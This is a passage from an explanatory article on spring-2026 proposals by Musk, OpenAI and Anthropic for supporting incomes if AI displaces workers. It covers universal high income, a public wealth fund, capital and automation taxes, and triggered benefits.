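# Musk's "universal high income" and the other AI income proposals of spring 2026

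## What was proposed in spring 2026, and the ideas behind it

Universal high income is Elon Musk's term for government payments to everyone that are large enough for a comfortable life. Musk, who heads the carmaker Tesla, the rocket company SpaceX and the AI company xAI, called for it on April 17, 2026, in a post on X, the social network he owns. He wrote that "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" was the best answer to unemployment from AI. He added that the checks would not cause inflation, because AI and robots would increase the supply of goods and services far more than the money supply grew. He gave no amount. Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs ‘universal high income’ to combat AI job losses* reported that he had pinned the post to the top of his account, and International Business Times' *Elon Musk Advocates Universal High Income Government Checks* (2026)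 reported more than 11 million early views.

Musk's proposal was one of several. Between April 6 and June 10, three leading AI companies or their heads set out how the United States should support people if AI takes their work.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made the first proposal on April 6, when it released a paper of policy recommendations that included a public wealth fund, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the web page that accompanies the paper, calls the ideas "early and exploratory". At an infrastructure conference in Washington in March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that capitalism had depended on some balance of power between labor and capital, and that the balance changes once people can hardly outwork a computer chip. He did not think anyone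 knew what to do about it, according to Lichtenberg's *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (2026).

Musk's post came eleven days after OpenAI's paper. Altman then returned to the subject in an interview with Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic. He said he no longer thought fixed cash payments were enough on their own and that he favored forms of shared ownership. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) dates the interview to May, slightly later than the April 29 date in the podcast listing for The Most Interesting Thing in AI's *Sam Altman on Where AI Models Go Next, with Nicholas Thompson* (2026).

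The last of the three was Dario Amodei, chief executive and co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argued that a large and permanent fall in the demand for labor would probably call for long-term income support for a significant part of the workforce. Alongside the essay, Anthropic (2026) published a framework in which public support grows with unemployment. *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026) dates the announcement to Wednesday, June 10.

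Musk, Altman and Amodei run competing companies, and some of these plans would tax those companies or place part of them in public ownership. In its paper, OpenAI raised the possibility of higher taxes on corporate income and on "sustained AI-driven returns" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Amodei wrote of taxes on "relevant companies". In June 2026, WBOC, a local broadcaster, carried a report that Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX were all moving toward their first public sales of shares. Anyone buying those shares has an interest in how much of the companies' future profit the state intends to take.

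An executive's offer to pay more tax carries some weight because it goes against his company's immediate interest. But he may also have commercial reasons to want income support. Robert Reich, a former US labor secretary quoted by Knight, observed that AI companies will need a public with enough money to buy what AI produces. Semafor called universal high income the least Musk could do, given what he stands to earn if his Optimus robots replace human workers.

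### Work, capital and the state

Nearly all income comes from work, capital or the state. Most working-age adults earn theirs by working, like a nurse or truck driver whose employer pays them for their hours. Capital means things people own that bring in money, such as shares, bonds and rental housing. The state provides pensions, unemployment benefits and food assistance, which it funds mainly by taxing wages, profits and spending, or by borrowing against future taxes. A large loss of wages therefore strains public finances, because more people need benefits while fewer wage earners pay for them.

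Economists track the labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. The official US measure covers nonfarm businesses and counts benefits as well as wages. It was 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to preliminary figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

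The labor share falls when total pay grows more slowly than the value of what businesses produce, so it can fall even when pay rises. This happened over the year to the third quarter of 2026, when BLS found that output per hour rose 2.1 percent, hourly pay after inflation rose 1.0 percent, and hours worked rose 0.2 percent.

The decline did not begin with AI, either. The labor share was 63.9 percent in the first quarter of 2000, as Popular Information pointed out, more than two decades before ChatGPT appeared. The record low is a reason to take the subject seriously, but by itself it cannot show how much of the recent drop comes from AI and how much from whatever was already pushing the share down.

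The labor share matters for public revenue because governments rely so heavily on taxing wages. The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026) reports that individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied $2,831 billion of the $3,320 billion that the federal government collected from October 2025 through April 2026, or about 85 percent. (Payroll taxes are the taxes on wages that pay for Social Security and part of Medicare.) The 85 percent overstates the role of work, since people also pay income tax on dividends and capital gains. Withheld taxes, most of which employers take out of paychecks, are a better guide. They came to $2,228 billion, about two-thirds of all federal revenue.

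The core of Anthropic's fiscal argument is that labor is taxed at much higher effective rates than capital. If income moved from wages to profits, the present tax system would therefore collect a shrinking share of a growing economy just as income support became more expensive.

Suppose, for illustration, that a government takes 25 percent of labor income and 10 percent of capital income. If labor receives 60 percent of national income and capital 40 percent, the government collects 19 percent of national income, 15 from labor and 4 from capital. If labor's share drops to 40 percent, the same tax rates bring in 16 percent, 10 from labor and 6 from capital. The economy would then have to be about 19 percent larger to produce the same revenue. At 2.2 percent annual growth, the long-run rate for US output per hour, that would take about eight years. It would take far less time if AI made the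 economy grow much faster, as Amodei thinks it may.

Raising the tax on wages cannot solve the problem in the extreme case where almost all output goes to capital. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) use a standard model in which capital and labor each receive a fixed fraction of output. As capital's fraction approaches one, the most that any tax on labor can raise, as a share of output, approaches zero. They conclude that governments would need to tax something else, beginning with consumption. They acknowledge that their argument is conditional, since demand for some goods and services that people produce may survive even very capable machines. They concentrate on scenarios of heavy job displacement because existing tax advice would fail most badly there. Anthropic's framework cites earlier work by the same two economists for its claim about the tax base, so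 the two documents should not count as independent support.

OpenAI's paper similarly suggests that AI may expand profits and capital gains while reducing reliance on labor income and payroll taxes, which could erode funding for Social Security, Medicaid, food assistance and housing aid. InvestmentNews quotes the passage in *OpenAI calls for taxing AI use to shore up fraying safety nets*.

ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank that works on technology policy, rejects the forecast, largely on historical grounds. It argues that the US labor share mostly stayed between 57 and 64 percent from the 1950s to 2023 despite major technological change, and that workers who lost jobs to automation often moved into new occupations, some of them created by the new technology. It also warns that heavier taxes on capital would weaken the incentive to invest. Assuming both use the same measure, the latest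 official figure of 53 percent is below ITIF's range, and this weakens the argument from past stability. But a fall to that level over a quarter of a century is far from a collapse. The two camps disagree about whether AI will behave like earlier machines, which took over particular tasks and left people with others, or will replace human work in general, in which case history is a poor guide.

### Basic income, public funds and shares

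If wages did shrink on that scale, people would have to get their income from capital or from the state. The proposals of spring 2026 use both sources. Three terms recur in them.

A universal basic income, or UBI, is a regular cash payment to every person, whatever their income or work. A well-known example is Andrew Yang's plan in the 2020 presidential campaign to pay every American adult $1,000 a month. The Basic Income Earth Network, an international charity that promotes the idea, uses a stricter definition on the site where Knight writes, under which the payment must be periodic, in cash, to individuals rather than households, and free of any means test or work requirement. Unemployment insurance doesn't qualify, since it goes only to people who have lost a job and usually stops after some months. The definition sets no amount, although advocates usually have in mind something near the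 cost of basic needs. Musk's universal high income would meet the definition if the checks came regularly and without conditions. It would be more generous than the usual UBI, and Fox Business noted that many of its supporters hope to end the need to work, whereas a UBI would support people who mostly go on working.

A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund. The state can spend the returns on public services or pay them out to citizens. Alaska, for example, invests part of its oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. Such a fund gives the state capital income, so benefits depend less on taxing wages and more on how the investments perform. Someone also has to supply the money or shares that the fund starts with.

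An equity stake is ownership of part of a company through its shares, with or without voting rights. Someone who holds 100 of a company's 10,000 shares has a 1 percent stake, receives 1 percent of any dividend, and gains or loses money as the share price moves. A citizen might hold shares directly in a personal account or indirectly through a government-run fund.

These arrangements can overlap. In remarks that Knight quotes, Reich imagines a sovereign wealth fund that owns half of all shares in AI companies and pays every citizen an annual dividend. To recipients, that dividend would look much like a basic income, but it differs in where the money comes from and in what happens to the payment when AI companies have a bad year.

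### Four points of difference

The proposals differ first in what people would receive. Cash and shares of equal value cost the giver the same on the day, but they help the recipient in different ways. A check for $10,000 covers several months' rent. Shares worth $10,000 that pay a 4 percent dividend bring in $400 a year, and after a decade they may be worth several times as much or nothing. A government could also give people job training, a supplement to low wages or computing power.

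To fund the payments, a government can tax, borrow, create money or draw on assets it already owns, and each choice puts the cost on different people. Possible taxes include those on capital gains, company profits, consumer spending and the use of AI. A company may pass the cost of a tax on to its customers, as an AI developer would if it raised its prices to cover a tax on AI use.

It is hard to decide when a program should start. When Anthropic published its framework, the most recent US unemployment rate was 4.3 percent, WBOC reported, so a program that began immediately would have started in a fairly ordinary labor market. A government could instead set a trigger, such as an unemployment rate at which a benefit starts or grows automatically. A trigger avoids spending money on a crisis that never comes, but the statistic it relies on may show the damage late, or miss it when people keep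 their jobs at lower pay. Waiting does the most harm to investment funds, because they need time to grow. At a return of 5 percent a year, $1,000 grows to about $1,630 in ten years and $2,650 in twenty, so a fund that starts only after the jobs have gone will have little to pay out when people need it.

Last, someone would have to control the system. Congress could set the size of the payment each year, or write a formula into law that later politicians would find harder to change. A fund would need managers and rules about what they may buy and when they may sell. If the fund owned voting shares in AI companies, its managers would have a say in running them. With non-voting shares, the public would still get part of the profits, but founders and private investors would make the decisions.

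## Musk's proposal for large federal checks to everyone

In a two-sentence post on April 17, Musk wrote: "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government is the best ..." Widerquist (2026), in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, called the prediction about output and inflation possible but naive.

When users asked how everyone could afford luxuries such as a penthouse, Musk replied that "everyone can have a penthouse if they want". He said output would be "several orders of magnitude higher than today's economy", according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Proposes ‘Universal High Income’ to Combat Rising AI Unemployment* (2026). An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so even two would mean an economy 100 times its present size. Reaching that size in 20 years would require growth of about 26 percent a year. A penthouse is an odd example, since a building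 has only one top floor no matter how little it costs to build, but the reply gives an idea of how much growth Musk was assuming.

News outlets disagreed about who would get the checks. The Washington Times (2026), in an article its AI desk produced with the help of AI, described payments to Americans displaced by the technology. eWeek described recurring checks to every citizen. That is closer to what Musk wrote, since "universal" includes people who still have jobs, although he mentioned neither citizenship nor how often the checks would come. He proposed the checks as a response to unemployment but did not limit them to the unemployed. At that spring's unemployment rate, payments to the unemployed alone would have reached about 7 million people, while universal payments would have reached some 270 million adults.

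### From a forecast to a federal payment

Musk had been using the phrase "universal high income" for more than two years before the April post. Hilotin (2026), in *Elon Musk*, traces it to a 2023 conversation with Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, in which Musk predicted an "age of abundance" with universal high income in place of universal basic income. That prediction was about living standards. International Business Times considered the April post his most explicit endorsement of federal checks as the way to provide the income.

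In late 2025 Musk talked mostly about work. At the U.S.-Saudi Investment Forum in November, he predicted that work would become optional within 10 to 20 years, as reported in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He compared a job to a vegetable garden, which some people keep because they enjoy it, even though they could buy vegetables at the store. He soon made a bolder claim about money on People by WTF (2025), a podcast hosted by the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath, where he discussed a future in which "money disappears as a concept", as quoted in *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked* (Lichtenberg, 2026). On this view, wages are a way of allocating labor, so they are unnecessary in an economy run by machines.

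Musk also argues that people will not need to save if work is optional and goods are plentiful. When Michael and Susan Dell pledged $6.25 billion to Trump Accounts, the new federal investment accounts for children, he called it a nice gesture but added that there would be "no poverty in the future and so no need to save money". In January 2026 he told listeners of *Moonshots*, a podcast hosted by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, not to worry about "squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years", because saving would be irrelevant if the things he and the others on the show had been predicting came true. He acknowledged that he was more optimistic than most people, and warned that abundance could bring social unrest and a crisis of meaning.

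The April post therefore added to an existing forecast the claim that the federal government would pay. Musk returned to the idea in June, during a discussion on X about government oversight of AI. "Better just to send money directly to the people from the Treasury", he wrote, according to *Elon Musk proposes direct Treasury payments to Americans in AI-driven economy* (Mullick, 2026). He repeated his argument about inflation and now predicted that prices would eventually fall.

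Musk gave the fullest account of his proposal in July, in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026). Interviewers seldom press him for specifics, as Gizmodo observed in *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview*, but Zanny Minton Beddoes, The Economist's editor-in-chief, asked what people would live on without jobs and whether taxes on capital would have to rise. Musk answered that the Treasury "should just simply issue people checks". When she asked where the revenue would come from, he replied that the government could create the money "in the database". He argued that inflation depends on the ratio of money to goods and services, so if output rose by 1,000 percent and the money supply rose by less, prices would fall. He predicted that money would not matter by 2036, but conceded that people would need it until then and that the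 transition would be bumpy.

On September 29 Musk spoke to reporters at the White House, beside President Trump. He described universal high income as part of the most likely outcome of AI and promised everyone better medical care than he gets himself. "Not if they haven't got a job," a reporter called out. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *“AI, or SI, pardon me” will give you better healthcare* that Musk answered that jobs had always changed. He gave the example of buildings once full of people who calculated bank interest by hand. He had used the same example in July, but that time he also said that AI would be able to do any job better than any person.

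The role of the checks changed, at least in emphasis. Until 2026 Musk mostly predicted universal high income. From April to July he recommended that the government pay it, and by July he had said where the money could come from. At the White House he went back to predicting it, and he talked more about jobs changing than about jobs being lost. That setting called for reassurance, and he did not withdraw his earlier recommendation, so the shift may be weak evidence of a change in his views.

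In the autumn Musk also began to offer people shares. On October 19 he pledged American children SpaceX stock worth about $10.8 billion, or roughly 1 percent of his holdings in the company (Goswami, 2026, *Musk to gift SpaceX shares to American children*). On November 25 the offer doubled when SpaceX, which now develops AI as well as rockets, pledged one share to every active Trump Account and Musk pledged to match it (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Elon Musk, SpaceX pledge major stock donations to active Trump Accounts*). He had questioned the purpose of these accounts a year before. Any American child under 18 can have one, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX’s Gwynne Shotwell pledges $320M in stock to Trump Accounts*, but a child without an active account would apparently get nothing.

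The enlarged pledge is worth $18 billion, according to *Musk makes $18 billion SpaceX stock pledge for every kid in America* (Berkowitz, 2026), or about $250 in stock for each of the roughly 73 million children in the United States. Even as a yearly gift, that is very different from an income. Existing shareholders will bear part of the cost, because SpaceX is issuing new shares for its half, which shrinks their percentage of the company. Musk's half will arrive only after June 2027, when the post-listing ban on selling his shares ends, according to *Elon Musk vows SpaceX share for 'all kids in America every year'* (Lin, 2026).

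### The argument for the checks

Musk has not laid out his reasoning in one place, but most of it can be pieced together from these statements. It starts with AI supplying the intelligence and humanoid robots the physical labor, so output would no longer depend on the number of available workers. Robots could also build more robots, making goods and services very cheap. Musk told The Economist that enough robots with enough intelligence would create a "quasi-infinite economy".

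This depends on more machines than exist today. Hilotin writes that it would require, among other things, cheap and reliable robots, plentiful energy and a huge expansion of automated manufacturing. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk says money ‘will stop being relevant’ in the future* that Musk wants Tesla's Optimus robots to account for 80 percent of the company's value, but that their production has been delayed several times.

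Next, people stop earning wages. Musk expects AI to take over work done at a computer or on the phone very soon, and physical work once the robots are ready. An employer has little reason to hire a person for a job that a machine can do better and more cheaply. Sanjeev Sanyal, an economist who has advised India's finance ministry, rejected this part of the argument in a reply that eWeek quotes. He expects AI to create new jobs, as earlier technologies did, and thinks universal high income would bankrupt any government that tried it.

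Reich argues that companies need customers with money to spend, a concern Knight attributes to AI leaders in general. This supports Musk's proposal, though Musk himself talks far more about supply. The argument is weaker than it looks, because the owners of the machines could do much of the spending themselves. Musk, for example, plans costly bases on the moon and Mars. Spending like that could keep factories busy while most people had very little. The better reason for the checks is that people without wages would otherwise have no claim on what the economy produces.

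If they need a claim, a payment from the state is the simplest way to provide one. The Treasury already sends tax refunds and Social Security benefits to tens of millions of people. If everyone is paid, officials don't have to decide whether a particular person lost their job because of AI or something else. The payment also reaches people whom unemployment insurance misses. Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania whom Rogelberg interviewed, points out that this insurance requires a work history, which young people who can't find a first job may not have.

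But abundant output would not produce the checks by itself. The investor Vinod Khosla, who shares much of Musk's optimism about AI, responded to the prediction that money won't matter in 2036 by adding "only if the politics permits this great abundance". Lichtenberg describes the underlying worry that a small elite could thrive while everyone else faced economic insecurity. Marinescu also fears that the people who gain from AI will refuse to pay for those who lose. Musk's plan to create the money would avoid a fight over taxes only if he is right about inflation.

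### What Musk has left open

Musk has not given an amount, eligibility rules, a timetable or a draft law (Barrington, 2026, *Elon Musk Wanted Trillions Cut From Washington*). He has not given a funding plan either, although his remarks about creating money come close to one.

His comments on tax make it less clear how the checks would be funded. In July he said he would probably pay "many trillions in tax" over time and was fine with that. But when Minton Beddoes asked whether he should pay more to fund transfers, he disagreed, saying he already pays a great deal and that taxation would become "somewhat irrelevant" in the future he expects. The Economist's article about its interview, *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, says he suggested that large-scale redistribution of wealth may be necessary. In the exchange about incomes, though, Minton Beddoes brought up redistribution,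 and Musk responded by proposing checks from the Treasury.

How large the checks can be depends on when they start. If a "high" income means $50,000 a year for each of 270 million adults, the annual cost would be $13.5 trillion. That is nearly twice the $7 trillion the federal government spent in fiscal 2025 and about 45 percent of the present US economy. The same checks would take about 4.5 percent of an economy ten times as large. The missing start date is therefore a more serious gap than the missing amount. Checks of this size would be ruinous in 2027 but could be affordable in the economy Musk predicts for 2036, and he has not said what level of output or unemployment should trigger them.

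Later in the July interview, Musk argued that European welfare states attract migrants by offering substantial benefits to anyone who comes. A comfortable income for every US resident would be a far stronger attraction. By his reasoning, he would need to limit the checks to citizens or long-term residents and specify who "universal" covers.

The Treasury can pay out only what Congress has appropriated, so it could not start sending checks on its own authority. It also could not create the money on its own, because the Federal Reserve, the central bank, has most of the control over the money supply. Musk has not said how he would change that arrangement. Some of his critics worried that a government that sends everyone a check could withhold it for political reasons.

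### The checks and DOGE

A year earlier, Musk had been trying to shrink federal spending. Semafor's *SpaceX, US government discuss stock donation for Trump Accounts* (2026) reports that he led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting drive, during four months in government. DOGE originally aimed to save $2 trillion. Barrington reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, could not verify the claimed savings for 96 percent of the grants it examined. DOGE also claimed savings on a $1.7 billion defense contract from which it had cut nothing.

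In February 2025 Trump said he was considering returning 20 percent of DOGE's savings to Americans, and supporters spoke of checks of up to $5,000 for each taxpaying household. Musk said he would check with the president about the idea. That figure was based on DOGE saving the full $2 trillion, and the plan never became law. Unlike universal high income, the checks would have returned money the government had stopped spending elsewhere.

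Musk has partly explained the change. By December 2025 he was arguing that only AI and robotics could solve the national debt, then $38 trillion, and that they would cause "significant deflation" in the process, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says only AI and robotics can solve the ‘insanely high’* (2025). That month he also said on The Katie Miller Podcast's *Doge, AI, Mars, and the Future of Humanity* (2025) that he would not take on DOGE again. In July he told The Economist that he had "got carried away" with politics, but he still defended the aim of doing something about a deficit so large that interest on the debt exceeded military spending.

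He discussed the checks and DOGE about 20 minutes apart in that interview without connecting them. The most likely link is that he gave up on spending cuts as the answer to the debt and now hopes for growth, which would also make the checks affordable. He may also prefer paying people to paying organizations. He complained that foreign aid money supposedly meant for Africa went to a consulting firm's account in Washington, and a check from the Treasury would avoid that kind of middleman. Distrust of middlemen is a reason to send money directly, but it does not show that the government could afford checks of this size before the economy grows.

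## OpenAI's April paper on a public fund, new taxes and automatic benefits

Musk would have the government create the money, whereas OpenAI suggested higher taxes on capital and a public stake in the growth that AI brings. Its 13-page paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, contains 20 ideas, which the company listed in a newsletter, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*. Nine concern AI safety and oversight, and several others cover topics such as the electric grid and scientific research. Six directly concern people's incomes: a national investment fund, changes to the tax base, a safety net that expands automatically, benefits that workers keep when they change jobs, a share of employers' savings from AI, and support for caregivers.

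### The Public Wealth Fund

OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund would give every citizen, including those who own no investments, a stake in AI-driven growth. The richest 10 percent of Americans now own 93 percent of all equities, according to Gardels in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*.

The fund would first need money or shares. OpenAI wrote only that policymakers and AI companies should "work together to determine how to best seed the Fund". Congress could buy shares with tax revenue or borrowed money, though borrowing would make money only if the investments earned more than the interest on the debt. AI companies could donate shares. Congress could also require large companies to hand over new shares each year, as Gardels notes Altman has proposed elsewhere. A company with 1,000 shares that issued 25 new ones to the fund would spend no cash, but its existing shareholders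 would own a slightly smaller part of it.

A reader commenting on OpenAI's newsletter called the fund circular because it would need tax revenue from the same workers whose jobs AI was taking. That objection would apply to a fund that depended on wage taxes, but not to one that received shares or taxes on capital, which should become more valuable in the future OpenAI expects.

OpenAI suggested that the fund invest in "diversified, long-term assets" that would cover both AI companies and the many other businesses that use AI. Including the other businesses makes sense because, if AI developers compete hard on price, much of the gain may go to their customers, such as an insurer that processes claims more cheaply. A broad portfolio would also limit the damage if AI companies did badly, a risk that Fortune (2026) raised in a July article on Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for an AI wealth fund.

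Donated AI shares are the easiest way to start the fund, but they would leave it heavily concentrated in a few companies. Diversifying would be safer, but the fund's managers would have to sell part of the stake the public had just received, and large sales could push the price down. OpenAI did not address this conflict.

Finally, OpenAI wrote that the fund's returns "could be distributed directly to citizens", which leaves open the amount, the timing and whether any payment would be guaranteed. If managers paid out each year's profits, people would get nothing after a year of losses. Paying a fixed percentage of the fund's average value over several years would make the payments steadier.

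### Alaska's and Norway's funds

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, has its own program on the economics of AI. *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, Siddarth and Zaremba's announcement of the program, names the funds of Alaska and Norway as models.

Alaska amended its constitution in 1976 to create the Permanent Fund and made the first deposit in 1977, according to Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In*. At least a quarter of the state's oil and mineral royalties must go into the fund, and the legislature cannot spend the principal. Since 1982 the fund has paid an equal yearly dividend to nearly everyone who has lived in the state for a full calendar year. Each person received $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. Legislators decide each year how to divide the fund's earnings between dividends and public services. The dividend fell because they chose to pay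 less, not because the fund had lost two-thirds of its value.

Norway's government puts its oil and gas revenue into a fund that the Hoover Institution values at roughly $2 trillion. The fund invests abroad, and the government spends a small percentage of it each year through the ordinary budget. Norwegians therefore benefit through public services and lower taxes rather than an annual check. OpenAI's fund would work more like Alaska's, which pays residents directly.

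Alaska and Norway owned oil, so they could claim a share of the revenue every year. The U.S. government does not own the AI companies, so it would have to tax them, buy their shares or persuade them to give some away. A single gift would start a fund but would not keep adding to it the way oil revenue has added to the Alaskan and Norwegian funds for decades.

A US fund would also have to be very large. Paying $1,000 a year to each of 340 million people would cost $340 billion. If the fund paid out 4 percent of its value each year, it would need $8.5 trillion, more than the federal government spends in a year. Norway's fund holds about $350,000 for each Norwegian, and to match that, the United States would need a fund worth about four times its annual economic output.

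### Taxes on capital and automated labor

OpenAI's tax proposals respond to the concern that AI will shift income away from wages. Social Security is especially vulnerable to this shift because most of its money comes from a 12.4 percent tax that employers and workers pay on wages up to an annual limit. They pay another 2.9 percent for Medicare.

Suppose a company replaces an employee earning $60,000 with software that costs $20,000 a year, and the employee finds no other work. Social Security and Medicare lose $9,180 in payroll taxes, and the government loses about $5,000 in income tax. The company, which no longer pays the wage or its half of the payroll tax, makes about $44,600 more in profit and owes about $9,400 on it at the 21 percent federal rate. The government recovers roughly two-thirds of the lost revenue, and perhaps more if the software seller makes a taxable profit. But the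 corporate tax goes into the general budget, while Social Security depends mainly on its own payroll tax.

Congress would therefore have to raise money and then redirect it to Social Security. The program faces a shortfall even without AI. In February, the Congressional Budget Office projected that its trust fund for retirees and survivors would run dry by 2032, InvestmentNews reported. Medicaid and food assistance, which OpenAI also considers at risk, draw on general revenue, so a new tax on capital could support them more easily.

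OpenAI listed several ways to raise that revenue, starting with "higher taxes on capital gains at the top". A capital gain is the profit from selling an asset. The top federal rate on long-term gains is 23.8 percent, including a surtax on investment income, compared with 37 percent on wages. With a higher rate, investors who sell AI shares at a profit would pay more, but a founder who never sells would still owe nothing. His heirs could then sell the shares without paying tax on their growth in value during his lifetime.

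OpenAI gave no rate and did not define "the top". Vinod Khosla had made a more specific proposal in March. He would tax capital gains and wages at the same rates and use the revenue to exempt people earning under $100,000 from federal income tax, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI also mentioned higher taxes on corporate income. Because these taxes apply only to profit, they would raise little from a company that spends as fast as it earns, even if its share price soared. An AI developer might build data centers for years before it owed much.

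The vaguest item on the list, "targeted measures on sustained AI-driven returns," could mean a tax on unusually high profits. If investors normally expect 8 percent a year, a company with $10 billion invested would pay the higher rate only on annual profit above $800 million. Such a tax would spare ordinary investments but could discourage risky ones, since people who fund ten ventures may need one huge success to cover nine failures. Officials would also have to work out how much profit came from AI, which would be difficult in the case of a bank or retailer that uses AI throughout its business.

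The tax on automated labor got the most attention, although it was the proposal OpenAI made most cautiously. The company wrote that policymakers could rebalance the tax base partly by "exploring new approaches such as taxes related to automated labor", and Fortune quoted the full sentence. Several outlets made the proposal sound firmer. City AM's *OpenAI calls for ‘tax on automated labour’ as it sounds alarm* presented the tax as a demand and included it among the measures on AI-driven returns, although OpenAI listed them separately. Other outlets called it a robot tax.

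OpenAI did not explain what such a tax would cover. Charging companies for each job they automate would require proof that AI, rather than weak sales or a reorganization, had eliminated the job. It would also favor new companies that had never employed anyone in that role over older ones that had. A tax on all AI use would be easier to collect, but it would apply even when a nurse used AI to write up notes and kept her job.

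OpenAI would combine the new taxes with incentives for companies to "retain, retrain, and invest in workers", modeled on tax credits for research (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A research credit lets a company subtract part of its research spending from its tax bill. A similar credit for wages or training might save some jobs, but it would give back part of the revenue from the new taxes. It would also reward companies for keeping workers they had no plans to dismiss, unless Congress could exclude such cases.

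### Benefits that start automatically

Taxes and a fund might take years to set up, but people who lose their jobs need money within weeks. For them, OpenAI proposes that the government first make sure existing programs, including unemployment insurance, food assistance and Social Security, can work well at large scale. The government would then write into law a package of cash, training and wage insurance that would expand when AI-related disruption passed a set threshold and phase out as conditions improved.

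The first stage is easy to underestimate. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* explains that unemployment insurance, a joint federal and state program, replaces only part of a worker's wages. Congress's 2020 relief law, the CARES Act, added a flat $600 a week to these benefits, partly because many states' old computer systems could not quickly calculate a percentage of each person's former pay. Some people received more than they had earned at work, while others waited weeks for any payment. Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026) cited the act as evidence that Congress can move quickly in an emergency. It can, but the problems with the payments show why it would help to design the benefits beforehand.

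The numbers in this example are invented, not OpenAI's. The trigger might be an average unemployment rate of 6 percent over three months. Once the average reached that level, anyone drawing unemployment benefits would get an extra $100 a week, plus another $100 a week for each full percentage point above 6 percent.

In a hypothetical year, unemployment is 5.6 percent in January, 6.0 in February, 6.3 in March and 6.6 in April. The average for January through March is just under 6 percent, so payments stay the same. The average for February through April is 6.3 percent, and the extra payments begin in May, when the government publishes the April figure. A laid-off office worker who was getting $400 a week now gets $500. If the average reaches 7 percent, she gets $600. As unemployment declines, her payment falls in the same steps, and the extra money stops when the average drops below 6 percent.

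At 6.3 percent unemployment, nearly 11 million Americans would be out of work. If 4 million of them drew benefits, the extra $100 a week would cost about $21 billion over a year, a modest sum for the federal government.

The package would also include wage insurance. If the office worker had earned $60,000 and could find only a $45,000 job, a program that covered half the difference would pay her $7,500 a year. Such payments usually last for a limited period. They would help people who earned less than before but no longer counted as unemployed, and would make it easier to accept a lower-paid job instead of waiting for one that paid as much as the last.

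The automatic benefits suit a temporary shock better than a permanent one. Federal law already has a trigger that adds 13 weeks of unemployment benefits in states with high unemployment, but it usually requires the rate to be well above its level in the previous two years. If unemployment stays high, the rate eventually stops meeting that test, and the extra weeks can end while people are still out of work. After this became a problem in 2010, Congress let states compare the rate with an earlier year. A trigger based on a fixed rate, as in the invented example, would avoid the problem, but if AI kept unemployment above 6 percent permanently, the temporary payments would never phase out.

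The economist Ioana Marinescu deals with the two cases separately in *Resilient by Design*. She proposes longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance for workers displaced by AI. She also proposes a tax on the digital sector to pay for a small cash benefit for everyone, which the government could increase if jobs became scarce across the economy. Her plan is more specific than OpenAI's about what should happen if the jobs don't come back.

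Eligibility could also be a problem. OpenAI wrote of "temporary, expanded safety nets" for workers affected by "industry-specific displacement", according to Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'*. The think tank compares this to Trade Adjustment Assistance, a defunct federal program for workers who lost jobs to foreign competition, whose strict eligibility rules kept many people out. Searchlight would rather expand unemployment programs for all workers. That seems sounder, because laid-off workers have the same bills to pay whatever the reason for the layoff.

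OpenAI also proposed direct support for caregivers, arguing that their work has economic value even when nobody pays for it. The company's summary of the paper sets no amount. Unlike the automatic benefits, this support would not depend on losing a job.

### Benefits through employers

Many Americans get health insurance and a retirement plan through their employer, so losing a job can mean losing those benefits as well as pay. OpenAI proposed portable benefits, in which several sources would pay into "standardized accounts attached to the individual, not the job", as quoted by Reason (2026). A woman who worked part-time for a hospital and a delivery company could have both employers contribute to the same account, and she would keep it if she left either job. Reason, a libertarian magazine, dismissed most of OpenAI's paper as old and failed ideas, but it agreed that tying benefits to employers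 makes it harder for people to change jobs.

A portable account would protect what a worker had already built up, but contributions would stop when she lost her job. During a long period without work, the account would need money from another source, such as the government.

"Efficiency dividends" would come from employers rather than a public fund. OpenAI wants companies that cut costs with AI to share the savings with their workers through larger retirement contributions, better health coverage, bonuses or shorter hours. It suggested incentives for trials of a 32-hour week with no loss of pay and no drop in output, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Proposes Four-Day Workweek To Harness AI Productivity Gains*. Employers could make the shorter week permanent if the trial worked, or let workers save the hours as paid leave.

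Doing 40 hours of work in 32 requires each hour to produce 25 percent more. At the long-run US rate of productivity growth, 2.2 percent a year, that would take about ten years, and workers would have to take the entire gain as free time instead of higher pay. AI might help some offices reach that level much sooner. Even then, an employer could keep the savings or cut a fifth of the staff, and OpenAI proposed no way to prevent this. These dividends would also not help people who had already lost their jobs.

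### What OpenAI left undecided

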